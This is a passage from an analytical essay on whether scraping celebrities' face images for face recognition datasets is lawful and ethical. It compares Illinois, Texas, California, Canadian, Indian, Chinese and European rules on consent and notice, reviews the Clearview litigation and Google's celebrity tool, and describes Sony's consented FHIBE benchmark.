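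A federal judge in Chicago reached a similar conclusion about free speech in 2022. According to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*, Clearview had also argued that its scraping took place in New York and that few people in its database lived in Illinois. The judge let the case proceed, partly because the plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had contracts with hundreds of Illinois organisations.

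These rulings leave room for a defence that does depend on the subject's public role. EFF had argued that Clearview should receive the lower standard of protection because its templates did not address a matter of public concern and its purposes were purely commercial. Neither reason applies well to the reporter looking for legislators at a lobbyist's parties, because she is investigating how officials behave. She would have a serious argument that applying BIPA to her violates the First Amendment, though the Clearview courts had no reason to consider it. A company that trains general recognition software on actors' faces could use only the weaker part of that argument, that research is also a step towards expression.

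The ACLU and Clearview settled before trial. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its database. For five years, Clearview also may not serve Illinois agencies, including the police, or private companies located in the state. The order limits who can search the database, but Clearview may still work for federal agencies and other states. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing, and the court made no final decision on the merits.

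People whose faces Clearview had scanned also brought a class action in federal court. By 2025 the company had more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review, and in March of that year a judge approved a settlement that would give class members a 23% stake in the company. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (2026) set that approval aside in July 2026 because the nationwide class had no representative separate from those of the state groups (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026, *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*). The judges did not object in principle to paying people in equity or to a settlement without an injunction. After six years of American litigation against Clearview, courts have held that BIPA's consent rule survives a free-speech challenge at an early stage, but none has ruled after a trial that scraping famous or unknown faces broke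 it.

### Texas since January 2026

Texas has regulated biometric data since 2009 and added rules on online images and AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier* prohibits capturing a "record of hand or face geometry" for a commercial purpose unless the company first informs the person and gets her consent. Unlike Illinois, Texas doesn't require either step to be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. The statute doesn't define "commercial purpose", so a university that releases a dataset for free could reasonably argue that it has none.

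The new subsection (b-1) deals directly with scraping. A company cannot claim that someone was informed and consented merely because her picture is on the internet or in another public source, unless she made the picture public herself. A picture printed by a newspaper is therefore not evidence that she agreed to have a template made of her face, even if she is famous.

The rule would also be pointless if companies could freely compute templates from photographs, so it is hard to argue that Texas covers only scans of living faces. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* excludes data generated from photographs when it defines biometric data for a separate rule on government agencies, but the same legislators put no such exclusion in the rule for companies.

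The statute is unclear about pictures that an actor posts herself. On one reading, her post counts as both notice and consent, since the word "unless" would otherwise seem to have no effect. On another, the exception only stops (b-1) from applying, and the company must still meet the ordinary requirement to inform her before it captures the template. The stricter reading fits the rest of the statute better, because a person who posted a selfie in 2015 was not thereby informed about a company that did not exist yet. But a Texas judge could adopt either, and the looser reading would give self-publication far more legal effect than it has under Europe's exception for data a person has manifestly made public.

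Even a judge who took the looser reading would have to decide what counts as making a picture public. An actor's publicist may run her account, a scraper may find only a fan's repost of her selfie, or she may have deleted the original years ago. The statute does not address any of these situations. A careful company would record which account each picture came from and when it was public. The makers of name-list datasets generally kept no such record, since they took whatever a search engine returned.

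Many dataset makers won't have to answer these questions, because Texas exempts most AI training. Its biometric law does not apply to data used in developing, training, evaluating or distributing AI systems, unless the system is used or deployed to identify a particular person. A company could therefore compute face templates from pictures of actors, without their consent, to train software that estimates age or to help an image generator draw realistic strangers.

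Training a face recognition network is harder to classify. The network is eventually meant to identify people, but its makers may not be using it to identify anyone during training. The exemption probably protects a company that trains a network and keeps it in the laboratory, but not one that deploys the network to name faces. It is less clear whether the exemption protects a company that only releases the dataset and a customer does the naming. MS-Celeb-1M would be an easier case, since Microsoft's researchers built their network to output a celebrity's identity.

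Under subsection (f), a company that captures a template for training and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions must follow the rules on storing and destroying biometric data and can face penalties. The subsection does not mention the duty to inform people and get their consent, so a company might argue that it captured the templates lawfully for training and never has to ask for consent.

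Another exemption covers AI systems for preventing fraud, protecting security, or investigating "any other illegal activity", and it does not exclude systems that identify individuals. A company in Clearview's line of business would surely rely on it.

The two statutes give different results for the same pictures. For example, a company in Chicago and one in Austin might each have two photographs of an actor, one from a newspaper's report of a premiere and the other from her public Instagram account. Neither statute stops either company from saving the photographs. The Chicago company needs her written release to compute a template from either photograph, whatever the template is for. The Austin company needs no consent for either photograph if it is training software that will not identify anyone. If it is building an app that names celebrities, it needs her consent for the newspaper picture,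 and whether it needs her consent for the Instagram picture depends on which reading of "unless" a court accepts. The actor's fame does not affect any of these results.

### "Publicly available" in California

California law comes closer to treating fame as relevant. The state's Consumer Privacy Act applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds and protects California residents, including many film stars. Its definition of personal information excludes "publicly available" information. This category includes government records, information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or through "widely distributed media", and information disclosed by someone the person shared it with without restricting the audience. The Act also excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information that is a matter of public concern.

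Famous people appear in widely distributed media far more often than other people do, so more of the information about them falls outside the Act. A business that keeps a film star's magazine portraits as an ordinary picture archive probably owes her no duties under the Act. This is about as close as any of these statutes comes to the assumption behind celebrity datasets.

But California does not treat biometric information as "publicly available" if a business collects it without the person's knowledge. The Act's definition of biometric information also includes images of a face from which software can extract a template, if the business uses or intends to use them to establish identity. A company that scrapes an actor's portraits to build recognition software may therefore be collecting biometric information as soon as it saves them, whereas in Illinois the photograph itself would not count.

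A defender of scraping could rely on the exclusion for matters of public concern, which has no similar exception for biometrics. But the measurements of an actor's face are unlikely to qualify as a matter of public concern, even though her arrest might.

Even when the Act applies, it gives the actor less protection than BIPA would. A business must tell people what it collects and let them limit some uses of sensitive data, but it generally does not need an adult's consent first. The right to deletion covers information a business collected from the person, so it may not cover pictures scraped from a newspaper. She also cannot sue under the Act for the scraping, because it allows private suits only over certain data breaches. The right of publicity would serve her better against commercial uses of her identity.

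### Proving that a picture was used

Statutory rights are of little use to someone who can't show that a company has images of her face. Kimery's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (September 2026) reported a lawsuit accusing Meta of extracting biometric information from Facebook and Instagram photographs to develop face recognition for its glasses. Meta has asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss the claims, arguing that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photographs (Law360, *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*).

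Meta has reason to think this might work. Samsung defeated a suit by phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that result in 2026, as Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports. Suits against Meta may differ because it stores the photographs its users upload. But storing a photograph is different from computing a template from it, and only Meta knows for certain which pictures it used for training.

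Meta also argues that BIPA does not apply to it because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA does exempt affiliates of financial institutions. If the judge accepts this argument, a large technology company could avoid the law's requirements by owning a payments business, which seems an odd result for a statute that legislators wrote with finger-scan payments in mind.

A published name list makes proof much easier. A journalist who suspects that she is in MS-Celeb-1M can look for her name, find her folder and count the pictures. A name on the longer of Microsoft's two lists shows only that Microsoft invited others to find her pictures. A folder of her photographs is much better evidence, although she would still need to show that the defendant measured her face or obtained measurements of it.

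People whose faces are in a dataset without names can find out only by luck or through technical tests. CommonPool, for instance, has no index where they could look themselves up. Membership tests like those of Öztürk and Marcel might help to justify a demand for documents, but they are too unreliable to prove much alone. This rewards secrecy, because academics who published their lists are easier to sue than a company that trained on the same faces and told nobody. The people best able to enforce their rights are therefore those whose pictures went into the more open datasets.

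### Canada, India and China

Canadian privacy laws generally require consent, with an exception for publicly available information. Under the federal regulations, information in a magazine, book or newspaper qualifies only if the person it concerns provided it. In 2021 the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta concluded that the exception did not cover pictures on social media and that Clearview had collected them unlawfully. The three provincial regulators then ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in their provinces and to delete those it had.

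Clearview challenged the orders, and the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024. In May 2025 Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench of Alberta ruled partly in the company's favor. He held that Alberta's exception for public information was so narrow that it unjustifiably limited freedom of expression, since ordinary search engines also collect material from the web without consent. He widened the exception to cover what people intentionally post online without privacy settings. However, he accepted the Alberta commissioner's finding that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose, which the law requires even when consent is not necessary.

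Under that approach, someone may be able to scrape an actor's public selfie without her consent, but they must still justify their purpose. A university testing recognition software for racial bias has a better justification than Clearview had. The actor's fame would not make a bad purpose reasonable, though it might help to show that she supplied a portrait to a magazine.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 goes further and does not apply to personal data that people have themselves "made or caused to be made publicly available". The Act's example is someone who reveals personal data while blogging her views on social media. Under the timetable the government announced in November 2025, most of the Act's duties begin in May 2027.

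The words "caused to be" could matter a great deal for film stars. An actor who hires a publicist to send her portrait to newspapers has clearly caused its publication, and one who poses on a red carpet arguably has too. If a photographer catches her on a beach, she hasn't caused the picture's publication. Even when she has made a picture public, she could still argue that a template computed from it later is different data, which the exemption doesn't cover. The Act also exempts research that meets government standards and is not used to make decisions about particular people, which may help laboratories regardless of where the pictures came from.

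China's Personal Information Protection Law takes a middle course. Articles 13 and 27 let organisations use information that a person has disclosed, or that others have lawfully disclosed, "within a reasonable scope" unless the person clearly refuses. An organisation needs the person's consent if the use would have a major effect on her rights and interests. A celebrity could object to exclude her published portraits, if she knew which organisations to contact. The law also treats biometric data as sensitive, and processing it requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and normally separate consent.

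China's regulators have been more lenient towards training. The face recognition rules that took effect in June 2025 do not apply to processing faces in China for research and development or for training algorithms, although the general privacy law still does. Like the Texas exemption, this one regulates building a system less strictly than using it. It would help the maker of a celebrity dataset no more than someone who scraped pictures of schoolteachers.

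| Who published the image | What use is made of it | Whether fame matters |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper | A company keeps the photograph in an archive | Not under the Illinois or Texas biometric statutes, which leave everyone's photographs alone. Indirectly in California, where pictures from widely distributed media are generally exempt |
| A newspaper | A company trains software that will not identify anyone | No. Illinois requires a written release for any template, and Texas exempts the training |
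| A newspaper | A company sells software that names people | No. Illinois and Texas require consent, and California does not treat secretly collected biometrics as public |
| A newspaper | A reporter identifies politicians at a lobbyist's parties | Probably. Their public role strengthens a free-speech defence in the United States |
| The actor herself | A company trains software that will not identify anyone | No. Illinois still requires a release, Texas exempts the training, and India exempts anyone's self-published data |
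| The actor herself | A company sells software that names people | No. Her own publication may amount to consent in Texas, but so may an unknown person's |
| A fan, without asking her | A company computes a template to identify her | Very little. In China it could bear on whether the use is within a reasonable scope, but a major effect on her rights would still require consent |

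## Consent, notice and the right to refuse

None of the statutes on face templates treats fame as consent, and the argument that famous people consented tacitly fails because nobody clearly asked them. Dataset makers could have asked. Where asking everyone was impractical, they could still have told people about the pictures and removed anyone who objected.

### What counts as consent

Informed consent in research comes largely from medicine. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three elements: the person has enough information to decide, understands that information, and decides without coercion or undue influence, with the freedom to withdraw later. The GDPR similarly defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous" and lets people withdraw it at any time.

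To give informed consent, an actor would need to know which laboratory wanted her pictures, that software would learn from her face, and who else would receive the data. Anyone who plans to post a dataset for download would find it hard to tell her who will receive it, because they don't know themselves.

Specific consent is harder still, because other researchers find new uses for a dataset. In *From Human to Data to Dataset*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023) examined 125 datasets of people made from public sources to see whether those people could trace their own pictures. MS-COCO began as a dataset for recognising objects, but five other datasets in the sample used images from it, for purposes ranging from detecting shadows to classifying emotions. If an actor agreed to help software find faces in a crowd, that would not mean she had agreed to let a company judge her mood.

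Even critics of scraping can fail to ask for consent. According to *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020), Kate Crawford, who had criticized the lack of consent in scraped training sets, used a woman's face from a research dataset as the icon of a website on the subject. The project behind the dataset required its subjects' consent, but nobody had asked the woman about the website. The essay also insists that researchers must get consent beforehand, because consent after the fact makes no sense. That seems right about the collection itself, though an actor whose images a laboratory has already collected can still agree to future uses.

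Consent must also be freely given. A clause in a film contract would be a poor way to get it, because a newcomer who objects may lose the part. A child actor's parents can consent on her behalf, but Andrews and colleagues recommend also asking the child, in language she can understand, and leaving her out of the dataset if she is unwilling, even if her parents agree.

Andrews and colleagues suggest making withdrawal workable through either an online account where participants approve uses case by case or a board of participants that decides for everyone. Actors already have agents and unions that handle such permissions, so both ideas are at least as practical for them as for the general public.

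### A licence is the photographer's permission

Some dataset makers, like the Multi-Task Faces team, collect only pictures with Creative Commons licences and assume that this meets the need for consent. But when a fan licenses a picture of an actor, nobody has informed the actor or given her a chance to refuse, and the licence covers a very wide range of uses instead of a specific one. Consent also has to be revocable, but Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so even the fan can't take back permission from people who already have the picture and follow the terms.

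Creative Commons does not claim that its licences settle the question of consent. Dulhanty and Wong report that its chief executive, Ryan Merkley, warned in March 2019 about conflating copyright with privacy. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, the organisation has said that copyright is the wrong tool for protecting privacy, dealing with research ethics or regulating surveillance. If an actor objects to a portrait and the photographer does not, copyright law lets the photographer decide.

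A selfie is different, because the photographer and the subject are the same person. Someone who releases a selfie under a free licence has chosen to let strangers reuse it. That choice matters to some degree, but she probably did not have machine learning in mind. Scheuerman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who choose these licences do not necessarily expect research uses. They also cite a survey in which about two-thirds of Twitter users did not know that researchers might use their tweets, and almost half thought researchers were not allowed to. But those were ordinary users, and a film star's publicist probably knows more about what happens to published pictures.

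Andrews and colleagues call the reliance on licences a "loophole", but they overstate the law when they write that the GDPR treats any image containing a face as biometric data and requires consent to process it. Neither claim is true of every photograph. However, a photographer's licence is still not a lawful basis for processing the image.

### What ethics boards and conferences check

University researchers normally need approval from an ethics board (called an institutional review board in the United States) to photograph actors in a studio, but they often need no approval to download a million pictures of actors.

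American research ethics boards apply the Common Rule, a federal regulation covering research in which someone interacts with a living person or uses identifiable private information about them. Downloading a press photograph involves no interaction, and a published picture is generally not private under the rule, so a board may decide that the project has no human subjects. Even if it decides otherwise, a separate exemption covers research that reuses publicly available information. Under the rule, boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board reviewing a dataset like MS-Celeb-1M would therefore probably have had to ignore the possibility that surveillance companies would build on the research.

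These exemptions are sensible, because without them a historian might need a board's permission to write about a living politician from newspaper archives. A face dataset stretches their purpose, because its maker wants the politician's photographs as data and isn't interested in what she did.

Neither exemption depends on fame, so a board would treat a teacher's portrait on a school website much as it treats a film star's. A dataset maker who cites a board's exemption has shown that the pictures were public, but not whether the people in them were public figures.

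When researchers do need approval, critics can hold them to the plan that was approved. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* reports that the makers of Duke MTMC, the campus surveillance dataset, acknowledged filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections, both departures from the plan their board had approved. Their faculty supervisor apologised. Makers of scraped celebrity datasets usually have no approved plan that critics could hold them to.

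Conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work, could provide a second check. By 2023, NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, were asking authors to consider the ethical and social effects of their research. But Andrews and colleagues complained that the NeurIPS code required authors to follow human-subjects protocols only when people dealt directly with researchers or their systems. They added that computer vision conferences, where much face recognition research appears, had yet to adopt ethics review.

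Conference review also comes late, because by the time an author submits a paper, the laboratory has already collected the face images and may have put them on the web. Andrews and colleagues therefore want dataset makers to write a statement of purpose before collecting anything, and suggest that peers could review it then.

Researchers who study whether algorithms treat people fairly have also used scraped photos of celebrities. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed articles on algorithmic fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021 and found that 16 of them used CelebA.

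### How seldom dataset makers ask

In 2020 the journal Nature surveyed 480 researchers who worked on face recognition, computer vision and artificial intelligence. According to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, 193 of them, or 40%, thought that researchers should get specific informed consent from the people in pictures used for face recognition. Others thought it was enough to respect the licence conditions. ID Tech Wire reported that nearly 20% thought researchers should be able to use any photograph they found online.

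Just under half of the respondents wanted face recognition research to require an ethics board's approval, though far fewer were confident that the boards were capable of reviewing it. Two-thirds of the respondents came from Europe and North America, and researchers who answer a survey on ethics may care more about ethics than their colleagues do. The question as reported covered everyone pictured, so the results don't show how many respondents would have made an exception for celebrities. They do show that six years ago the field had no consensus that public pictures were free to use.

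Scheuerman and colleagues found that the makers of only two of the 125 datasets they studied mentioned consent. Flickr1024's makers had asked the copyright holders, who may not be the people pictured. FACEBOOK100's makers had permission from 50 people but may not have asked the friends who also appeared in the dataset. Some dataset makers argued that people had uploaded their pictures voluntarily. The makers of one dataset, drawn from a site where strangers rate each other's looks, wrote that users of the site "waive their privacy expectations".

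Three datasets came with an offer to remove pictures. For the Cross-Age Celebrity Dataset and IMDB-WIKI, the offer was to copyright owners. Only Celeb-DF, a collection of faked celebrity videos, came with an offer to the people shown.

Two out of 125 is a minimum, because a maker may have asked for consent without writing it down. Probably few makers got consent and then failed to mention it, though. Of the 125 datasets, 88 were selected at random, but the sample also deliberately included the ten most cited datasets and several notorious ones.

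Scheuerman and colleagues are surprisingly lenient towards celebrity datasets, writing that people expect celebrities' likenesses to circulate because being visible is part of the job, and that regular people may expect more privacy. About 29% of the datasets they studied included celebrities or other public figures. They add that dataset makers use the term "public figure" inconsistently.

A newer survey looked at deepfakes, the realistic fake pictures and videos that software makes of real people. Jeon, Jeon and Lee (2025), in *Deepfake Dataset Privacy*, reviewed 22 datasets for generating deepfakes and 41 for detecting them. They considered four things:

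1. whether the makers recruited participants with explicit consent;
2. whether they recorded consenting people themselves or took the data from online platforms;
3. whether they stated a licence and restrictions on use;
4. whether they offered a way to opt out or have data deleted.

By this standard, the makers of two generation datasets (9%) and eight detection datasets (20%) had considered privacy. All ten contain recordings of people who had agreed to take part, mostly hired actors or volunteers. When Jeon and colleagues found no mention of consent for data taken from the web, they assumed the makers had not asked for it.

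The survey in effect counted datasets with consent, because the other criteria made little difference to the result. Jeon and colleagues judged an offer to delete data insufficient, so Celeb-DF failed along with datasets whose makers offered nothing. They acknowledge that a yes-or-no label oversimplifies, and plan to replace it with a graded score. Four of the 20 generation datasets that failed are CelebA's pictures with better resolution or extra labels, so the decision not to ask for consent for CelebA accounts for five failures, including its own.

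Jeon and colleagues also write that fame alone does not justify unauthorised use of a celebrity's image. They give no argument for this beyond the general risks of releasing data. Their figures show how rarely dataset makers asked for consent, but do not establish whether they needed it.

### The duty to tell people

People can't refuse to be in a dataset they have never heard of, and most would struggle to find out whether they are in one. Of the 125 datasets that Scheuerman and colleagues studied, 27 drew on search engines, and the makers of 24 named no source more precise than "the Internet" or "the web". Anyone could download 75 of the 125 without filling in a form. For another 33, users had to accept an agreement first, but the researchers found no public list of who had done so. One website, exposing.ai, lets people search several datasets, but mostly by Flickr username, which helps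 the person who uploaded a picture more than the person in it.

If the maker of a dataset publishes the list of names, famous people can find out more easily than others whether they are in it, but someone still has to tell them that the list exists.

European law requires the dataset maker to inform people that it holds their data. Article 14 of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies when an organisation gets personal data from somewhere other than the person. The organisation must tell the person who it is, why it has the data and on what legal basis, what kind of data it holds, who will receive them, and how long it will keep them. It must also explain the person's rights, including the right to object, and say where the data came from and whether the source was public. Because the notice must say whether the source was public,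 the duty to inform also covers data taken from public sources.

The maker of a dataset has at most a month to notify the person pictured, and if it plans to pass the data on, it must notify her no later than the first disclosure. Someone who scrapes portraits on 1 March and releases them on 15 March therefore has two weeks to notify the people in them.

Article 14 has an exception for cases where informing people is impossible or "would involve a disproportionate effort", and it specifically mentions scientific research. A researcher may also rely on it if informing people would seriously impair the work. For example, a researcher measuring how often a news channel shows certain senators might not want to alert those who are friendly with the channel. Anyone who uses the exception must protect people in other ways, including by making the information public.

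*Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the British version of the GDPR, now lists some of the considerations that matter, including the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. The list is in the article on data collected directly from people, but the same considerations make sense for scraped pictures.

The European Commission has proposed a limited exemption for scientific research from the duty to inform people. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports broad support for the idea, with a recommendation to confine it to cases where informing people is impossible or would seriously hinder the research.

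### What it would take to notify everyone

The table shows how long it would take to contact the people in several datasets, assuming ten minutes per person to find a contact address and send a standard message, and 2,000 hours in a year of full-time work.

| Dataset | People | Hours | Full-time work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Task Faces, checked set | 240 | 40 | One week |
| Multi-Task Faces, full list | 640 | 107 | Less than three weeks |
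| CelebA | 10,177 | 1,696 | About ten months |
| MS-Celeb-1M, people with pictures | 100,000 | 16,667 | More than eight years |
| WebFace260M | 4 million | 666,667 | 333 years |

Ten minutes a letter is only an illustration, and answering replies takes time too. If one in ten of the 640 people wrote back and each reply took an hour to handle, the total would rise from 107 hours to 171, which is still about a month's work. The Multi-Task Faces team also checked 132,816 cropped faces by hand, which takes about 74 hours at two seconds a face. If the team could spend that long removing wrong faces, it can hardly call 107 hours of writing letters disproportionate.

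For 100,000 people the exception is more plausible, since few university laboratories could spare someone for eight years. But the maker decided how many people to include, and it seems wrong to let someone avoid a duty to each person by scraping more people. Software could also do much of the work, since a program that finds a hundred pictures of each person could probably find many of their agents' addresses.

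The exception also applies only "where and insofar as" informing people is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A maker that can't contact all 100,000 people can still write to the few thousand whose agents are easy to find, and publish a notice for the rest. A message to an actors' union might reach many of them at once.

Famous people are usually easier to reach than others, since film stars have agents and politicians have offices. This weakens the excuse for not telling them. A retired child actor or someone who was briefly in the news fifteen years ago is much harder to find, and a dataset maker might reasonably claim that notifying them would take disproportionate effort. But the case for treating such people as public figures is also weaker, so the disproportionate-effort and public-figure justifications mostly apply to different people.

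Some agents will throw the letter away, and others will ask for a fee. Asking for consent could also bias the dataset if, say, women who have been harassed online refuse more often than men. Software trained on the remaining faces might then work less well on women. This risk of bias is a serious objection to relying on consent alone, but it doesn't count against notifying people.

The way a dataset's maker treats people who don't reply can greatly change how many are included. Under an opt-in rule, the maker includes only people who agree, and under an opt-out rule it includes everyone who doesn't object. Suppose that 10% of the 640 celebrities agree, 5% refuse and 85% never answer. An opt-in dataset would have 64 people and an opt-out dataset 608.

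Fame gives some support to including people unless they opt out. Famous people expect strangers to use their pictures more than other people do, and they have staff who can answer a letter. For a small dataset of adult performers that stays inside one laboratory, a real letter and a fair deadline might be enough. For a dataset that anyone can download, silence is a much weaker basis for including people, because the 544 who never answered would be in it permanently.

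### The right to object

Someone who learns that she is in a dataset can object under Article 21 of the GDPR to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, if she gives grounds relating to her particular situation. The dataset's maker must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or the processing is for research that is necessary for a task in the public interest.

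An actor with a stalker has an obvious ground for objecting, and fame probably makes such grounds more common. The maker, however, may find it hard to show a compelling need for her pictures. Defenders of scraping often say that no individual makes a noticeable difference to a large training set. If they are right, a maker loses almost nothing by removing someone who objects.

European governments are now negotiating over how this right should apply to AI. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed on a position on changes to the GDPR. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, says their text keeps the Commission's plan to let AI companies rely on legitimate interests. A company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the person, who would keep the right to object.

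Max Schrems, the campaigner behind *Schrems v. Meta*, reads the text very differently. *AI* (2026), a statement from his group noyb, argues that the text assumes AI companies' interests prevail, and that its reference to objections adds nothing because the right to object would apply anyway. The point about objections is correct, but the claim about companies' interests is harder to judge before a court has interpreted the text, which may still change. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

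The Commission's proposal had also mentioned an unconditional right to object, but only in its explanatory recitals. Europe's data protection authorities said the text left the matter unclear and recommended writing any such right into Article 21, according to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*. With that right, an actor could get out of a laboratory's dataset without having to tell the laboratory about her stalker.

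### Google's list of celebrities

Google took several of these precautions when it built a tool that names celebrities in films and television programmes. It commissioned BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, to assess the tool before its release in October 2019. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) acknowledges that Google paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. The assessment did not examine how accurately the tool recognised people.

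BSR found no agreed definition of "celebrity" and recommended including only people who had deliberately sought a role in public life. Barnes and Schwartz (2019) announced the tool in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* and said that Google's list covered actors and athletes who earn their living mainly by choosing to appear on television or in films. This would exclude most of the people whose presence in MS-Celeb-1M caused complaints. It also excludes politicians, so a reporter could not use the tool to find out which of them had attended a lobbyist's parties. Google chose the people who had most clearly sought publicity, though the public has less reason to scrutinise them than it has to scrutinise politicians.

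Google used licensed images for its film-indexing tool. Only approved media companies and their partners could use the tool, and only on professionally produced material. Customers could not add anyone to the list of people it could recognize, even for private use. These limits prevented customers from using the tool to identify strangers.

Celebrities could also opt out, and Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition*, the tool's technical documentation, links to a form for doing so. But celebrities are unlikely to read documentation written for programmers. Barnes and Schwartz described no plan to write to the thousands of people on the list, although Google, with a list of performers and a large staff, could have done this much more easily than a university.

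BSR thought that a narrow definition of celebrity would respect the principle of informed consent. This repeats the waiver argument and has the same weakness. Licensing an image from a picture agency does not establish the pictured person's informed consent either. BSR itself warned that consent might pass through several levels of the industry and be hard to record.

BSR's assessment also gives reasons to doubt that celebrities have the least to lose. BSR points out that they face far more harassment and hate speech than most private people, and that someone could use labelled images to make misleading content about them. Some may also have agreed to the use of their image early on, without the information or power they needed to refuse. BSR still concluded that Google's measures gave the company a firm basis for reducing the risks, but noted that Google could see little of how customers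 used the tool and that competitors might sell a similar one without such controls.

### What an opt-out can achieve after release

An opt-out works well for a tool like Google's because the company compares each face with a gallery it controls. If Google deletes an actor's entry, the tool can no longer match her face and name her for any customer. Most makers of face datasets gave up that control when they released the data.

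| Where the actor's pictures are | What the maker can do if she objects | What the maker can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| In a gallery on the company's own servers | Delete her entry, so that the tool stops naming her | Matches that customers have already recorded |
| In a dataset with a register of users | Delete her folder and ask every user to do the same | Copies held by users who ignore the request |
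| In a dataset that anyone can download | Delete her folder from future downloads | Every earlier copy, and datasets that others derived from it |
| In a list of web links | Delete the links | Pictures that users have already downloaded |
| In a trained network | Retrain without her pictures | What other networks have learned from the same pictures |

A dataset of links gives people a little more control than a dataset of images, because later users can't download a picture that has been taken off its original website. This happened to PubFig, and the makers of a later dataset could use only the part that was still online. But Scheuerman and colleagues note that researchers often download everything once and never check whether the originals still exist. An actor also usually can't remove a photograph from a newspaper's website.

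The makers of FFHQ, a dataset of 70,000 faces from Flickr, offer an opt-out. Andrews and colleagues consider the offer hollow because the people in the dataset never chose to take part and may not know they are in it. Jeon and colleagues add that removing someone from Celeb-DF doesn't remove copies that others have passed on. An opt-out does have these limits, but removal still keeps the person's pictures from everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards, which could be hundreds of research groups if the dataset is popular.

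Trained networks are the hardest case. Deleting a picture from a dataset has no effect on a network that has already learned from it, and Scheuerman and colleagues report that retraining from scratch is the only way to be sure of removing what it learned. Companies resist retraining because of the cost. Withdrawing consent under the GDPR also does not make earlier processing unlawful, so training a network with an actor's consent remains lawful even if the actor later withdraws it.

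Retraining a model without an actor's photos would also do little to stop it from recognising her. In Dulhanty and Wong's test, the software recognised people it had never trained on almost as well as those in its training data. An actor who doesn't want software to name her should therefore care most about being removed from galleries, the sets of labelled faces that software compares new photos against. Leaving a training set mainly helps someone who doesn't want to contribute to the technology at all. That is a good reason to object, but a developer can fully respect it only before training starts.

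When a dataset is planned for release, Article 14's deadline for notifying people falls at about the last moment when an objection can still keep their pictures from reaching strangers. A careful dataset maker would notify people earlier, perhaps two months before release, and remove everyone who objected before training a network or distributing any copies.

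## Whether the same work can be done without scraping

Makers of face datasets have usually said that research needs a lot of data, but a need for face images supports scraping only if no other source would do. European law applies a similar test to legitimate interests, based on whether a less intrusive method would work just as well.

Whether the work can be done without scraping depends on the task. Training a general network takes many varied pictures of many people, as Boutros, Struc and colleagues explain in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition* (2023). A bias test needs far fewer pictures, but the tester has to know details such as the age and ancestry of the people in them. A journalist who wants to find one senator in a news archive needs pictures of that senator.

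### Testing for bias with volunteers

Researchers can already test for bias without scraping images. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI introduced the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories.

Three data vendors recruited the participants, who had to be adults and pass a short English test to show they could understand the forms. Sony told the vendors not to reward people for recruiting others or coach them through signing up, in case anyone felt pressured to hurry through the consent form. The form covered public release and the processing of biometric data. Each person could submit up to ten pictures, including old ones. Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people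 pictured was 12 times that minimum.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony then removes their pictures and tries to replace them with similar ones. Some copies that others have downloaded may still include the removed pictures, but unlike most people in face datasets, the participants know they are in the dataset.

Sony found it hard to verify consent. The team rejected 5,855 images over problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because of signs that the sender might not be the person pictured. In a random check of 400 of the remaining participants, the team found pictures of 14 online and removed those people. At that rate, about 55 of the people they did not check would have pictures online. Some of them may have submitted their own pictures, but the dataset probably still includes a few people who never agreed, despite a careful consent process.

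Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test three well-known face recognition networks, all of which were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her". They traced the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group, which developers can address. The test used images of volunteers instead of celebrities, but all three networks had been trained on scraped celebrity datasets, two on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M and one on VGGFace2.

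FHIBE has weaknesses as a test. It scores 69.6 on the Vendi score, a measure of visual variety, while three datasets collected without consent score between 86.2 and 151.2. Many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so it may make software look more reliable than it is. Its participants fall into 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and the median combination has nine images, too few to say much about most of these groups.

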